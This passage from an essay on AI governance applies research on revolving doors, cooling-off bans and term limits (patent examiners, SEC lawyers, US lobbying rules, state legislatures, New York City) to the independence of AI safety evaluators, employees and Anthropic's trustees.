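Patent examiners seem to go easy on companies that might hire them, as people usually assume officials do. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later employed them.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission mostly behaved differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, tracked 336 of them through 284 cases of alleged accounting fraud. Those who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher as officials, perhaps because a reputation for winning helped them get hired. But the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

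The prospect of a job at an AI company could make an evaluator either stricter or more lenient. If she finds a dangerous flaw that the company's own testers missed, she has shown the skill that the company pays for. But if her finding delays a launch by three months, the executives may be less inclined to hire her. Governments therefore have more reason to worry about officials who grant approvals than about those who look for faults, though in a small institute these may be the same people.

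The clearest evidence on cooling-off rules comes from the one-year US lobbying ban, which applies only to officials paid above a certain amount. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used federal payroll records to show that salaries cluster just below that threshold. In the agencies where outside jobs were most attractive, they estimated that about a third of the regulators near the threshold were giving up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the ban. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. So even a mild restriction matters to the people it covers, but a sharp cutoff gives them a reason to stay just below it.

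A longer ban would make hiring harder. The UK institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, a small fraction of what AI companies pay, and some people accept this because they expect to earn more later. Banning them from the industry for a year afterwards would in effect cut their pay again. The government could instead keep paying a departing evaluator while she waits. Six months at the top salary would cost about £72,500, and she would have no reason to court her next employer while still testing its models. Banks do this when they put departing traders on "gardening leave".

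### A date for leaving

An individual can set her own term limit. Dana could decide now to leave her company on 1 February 2030, whatever she thinks of it by then. Unlike a red line, a date doesn't need interpreting. Someone might persuade her that a 9,000-user preview doesn't cross a red line, but nobody could persuade her that the date hasn't arrived.

Her departure date would protect her as the final term protected Italy's auditors, because her managers have less to offer her once she isn't hoping for promotion. It also has a similar weakness, since she'll need another job and the most likely employers are other AI companies. Colleagues who know she is leaving may stop telling her things. If she turns out to be the only person there who would refuse to approve a bad model, leaving on schedule would be a serious mistake.

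A review date is more flexible. Every January, Dana could ask herself whether she would apply for her job if she didn't already have it. This avoids leaving for no reason, but she may have been co-opted by the time she answers. She could improve the review by writing down in advance what she expects the company to have done by that date, and showing this to the two outsiders who hold a copy of her red line. If they think she should leave and she stays, she has to explain why to people who remember what she said when she started.

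People seem to stay in jobs too long. The economist Steven Levitt ran a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, and reported the results in *Heads or Tails* (2021). On major questions such as whether to quit a job, people whose toss came up in favour of a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than people whose toss came up against it. The participants were volunteers already thinking about a change, and the study measured happiness, not independence. Still, it suggests that being prompted to leave a job is less risky than it feels.

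It's hard to know how many AI staff have set a leaving date, because they may have kept it private, as with red lines. Equity schedules also give people leaving dates, mostly bad ones. If Luis's $3 million vests over four years, he'll find it easiest to leave just after the last instalment, but by then he'll have had a financial interest in every release decision he took part in.

### More power for whoever stays

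Term limits that apply to only one group can shift power to another, as American state legislatures show. Many states adopted term limits for legislators in the 1990s. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), by John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief, draws on a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Legislators under term limits paid less attention to their districts' narrow demands and more to the state as a whole, which is roughly what a supporter of independence would hope for. But governors and officials gained influence over legislation, and committee chairs lost it.

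AI companies could easily repeat this. A safety committee whose members leave after three years will face a chief executive who has been there for ten and whose staff know where the old test results are. Term limits for overseers work best if permanent staff keep the records and answer to the committee. Companies could instead limit executives' terms, though the Anthropic founders' voting arrangement does the opposite.

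No term limit or cooling-off rule is publicly known to have been tested under pressure at an AI company. Anthropic's trustees have changed without any public dispute about whether one of them should stay. Cuéllar's move would have tested a waiting period if the Trust had announced one. Sunak accepted his lobbying conditions, and there is no sign that anyone powerful wanted them lifted.

New York City shows how officials can loosen the limits on their own terms. Its voters limited mayors and council members to two terms in a 1993 referendum and rejected a proposal to relax the limit in 1996. In October 2008, near the end of Mayor Michael Bloomberg's second term, the council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third, citing the financial crisis. Many of the council members were about to reach the limit. Bloomberg won again in 2009, and a year later the voters restored the two-term rule. The council could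 have avoided much of the conflict of interest by applying the change only to people who had not yet held office. If Anthropic ever caps its trustees' service, it could include a rule from the start that any later loosening of the cap applies only to people who have not yet served.
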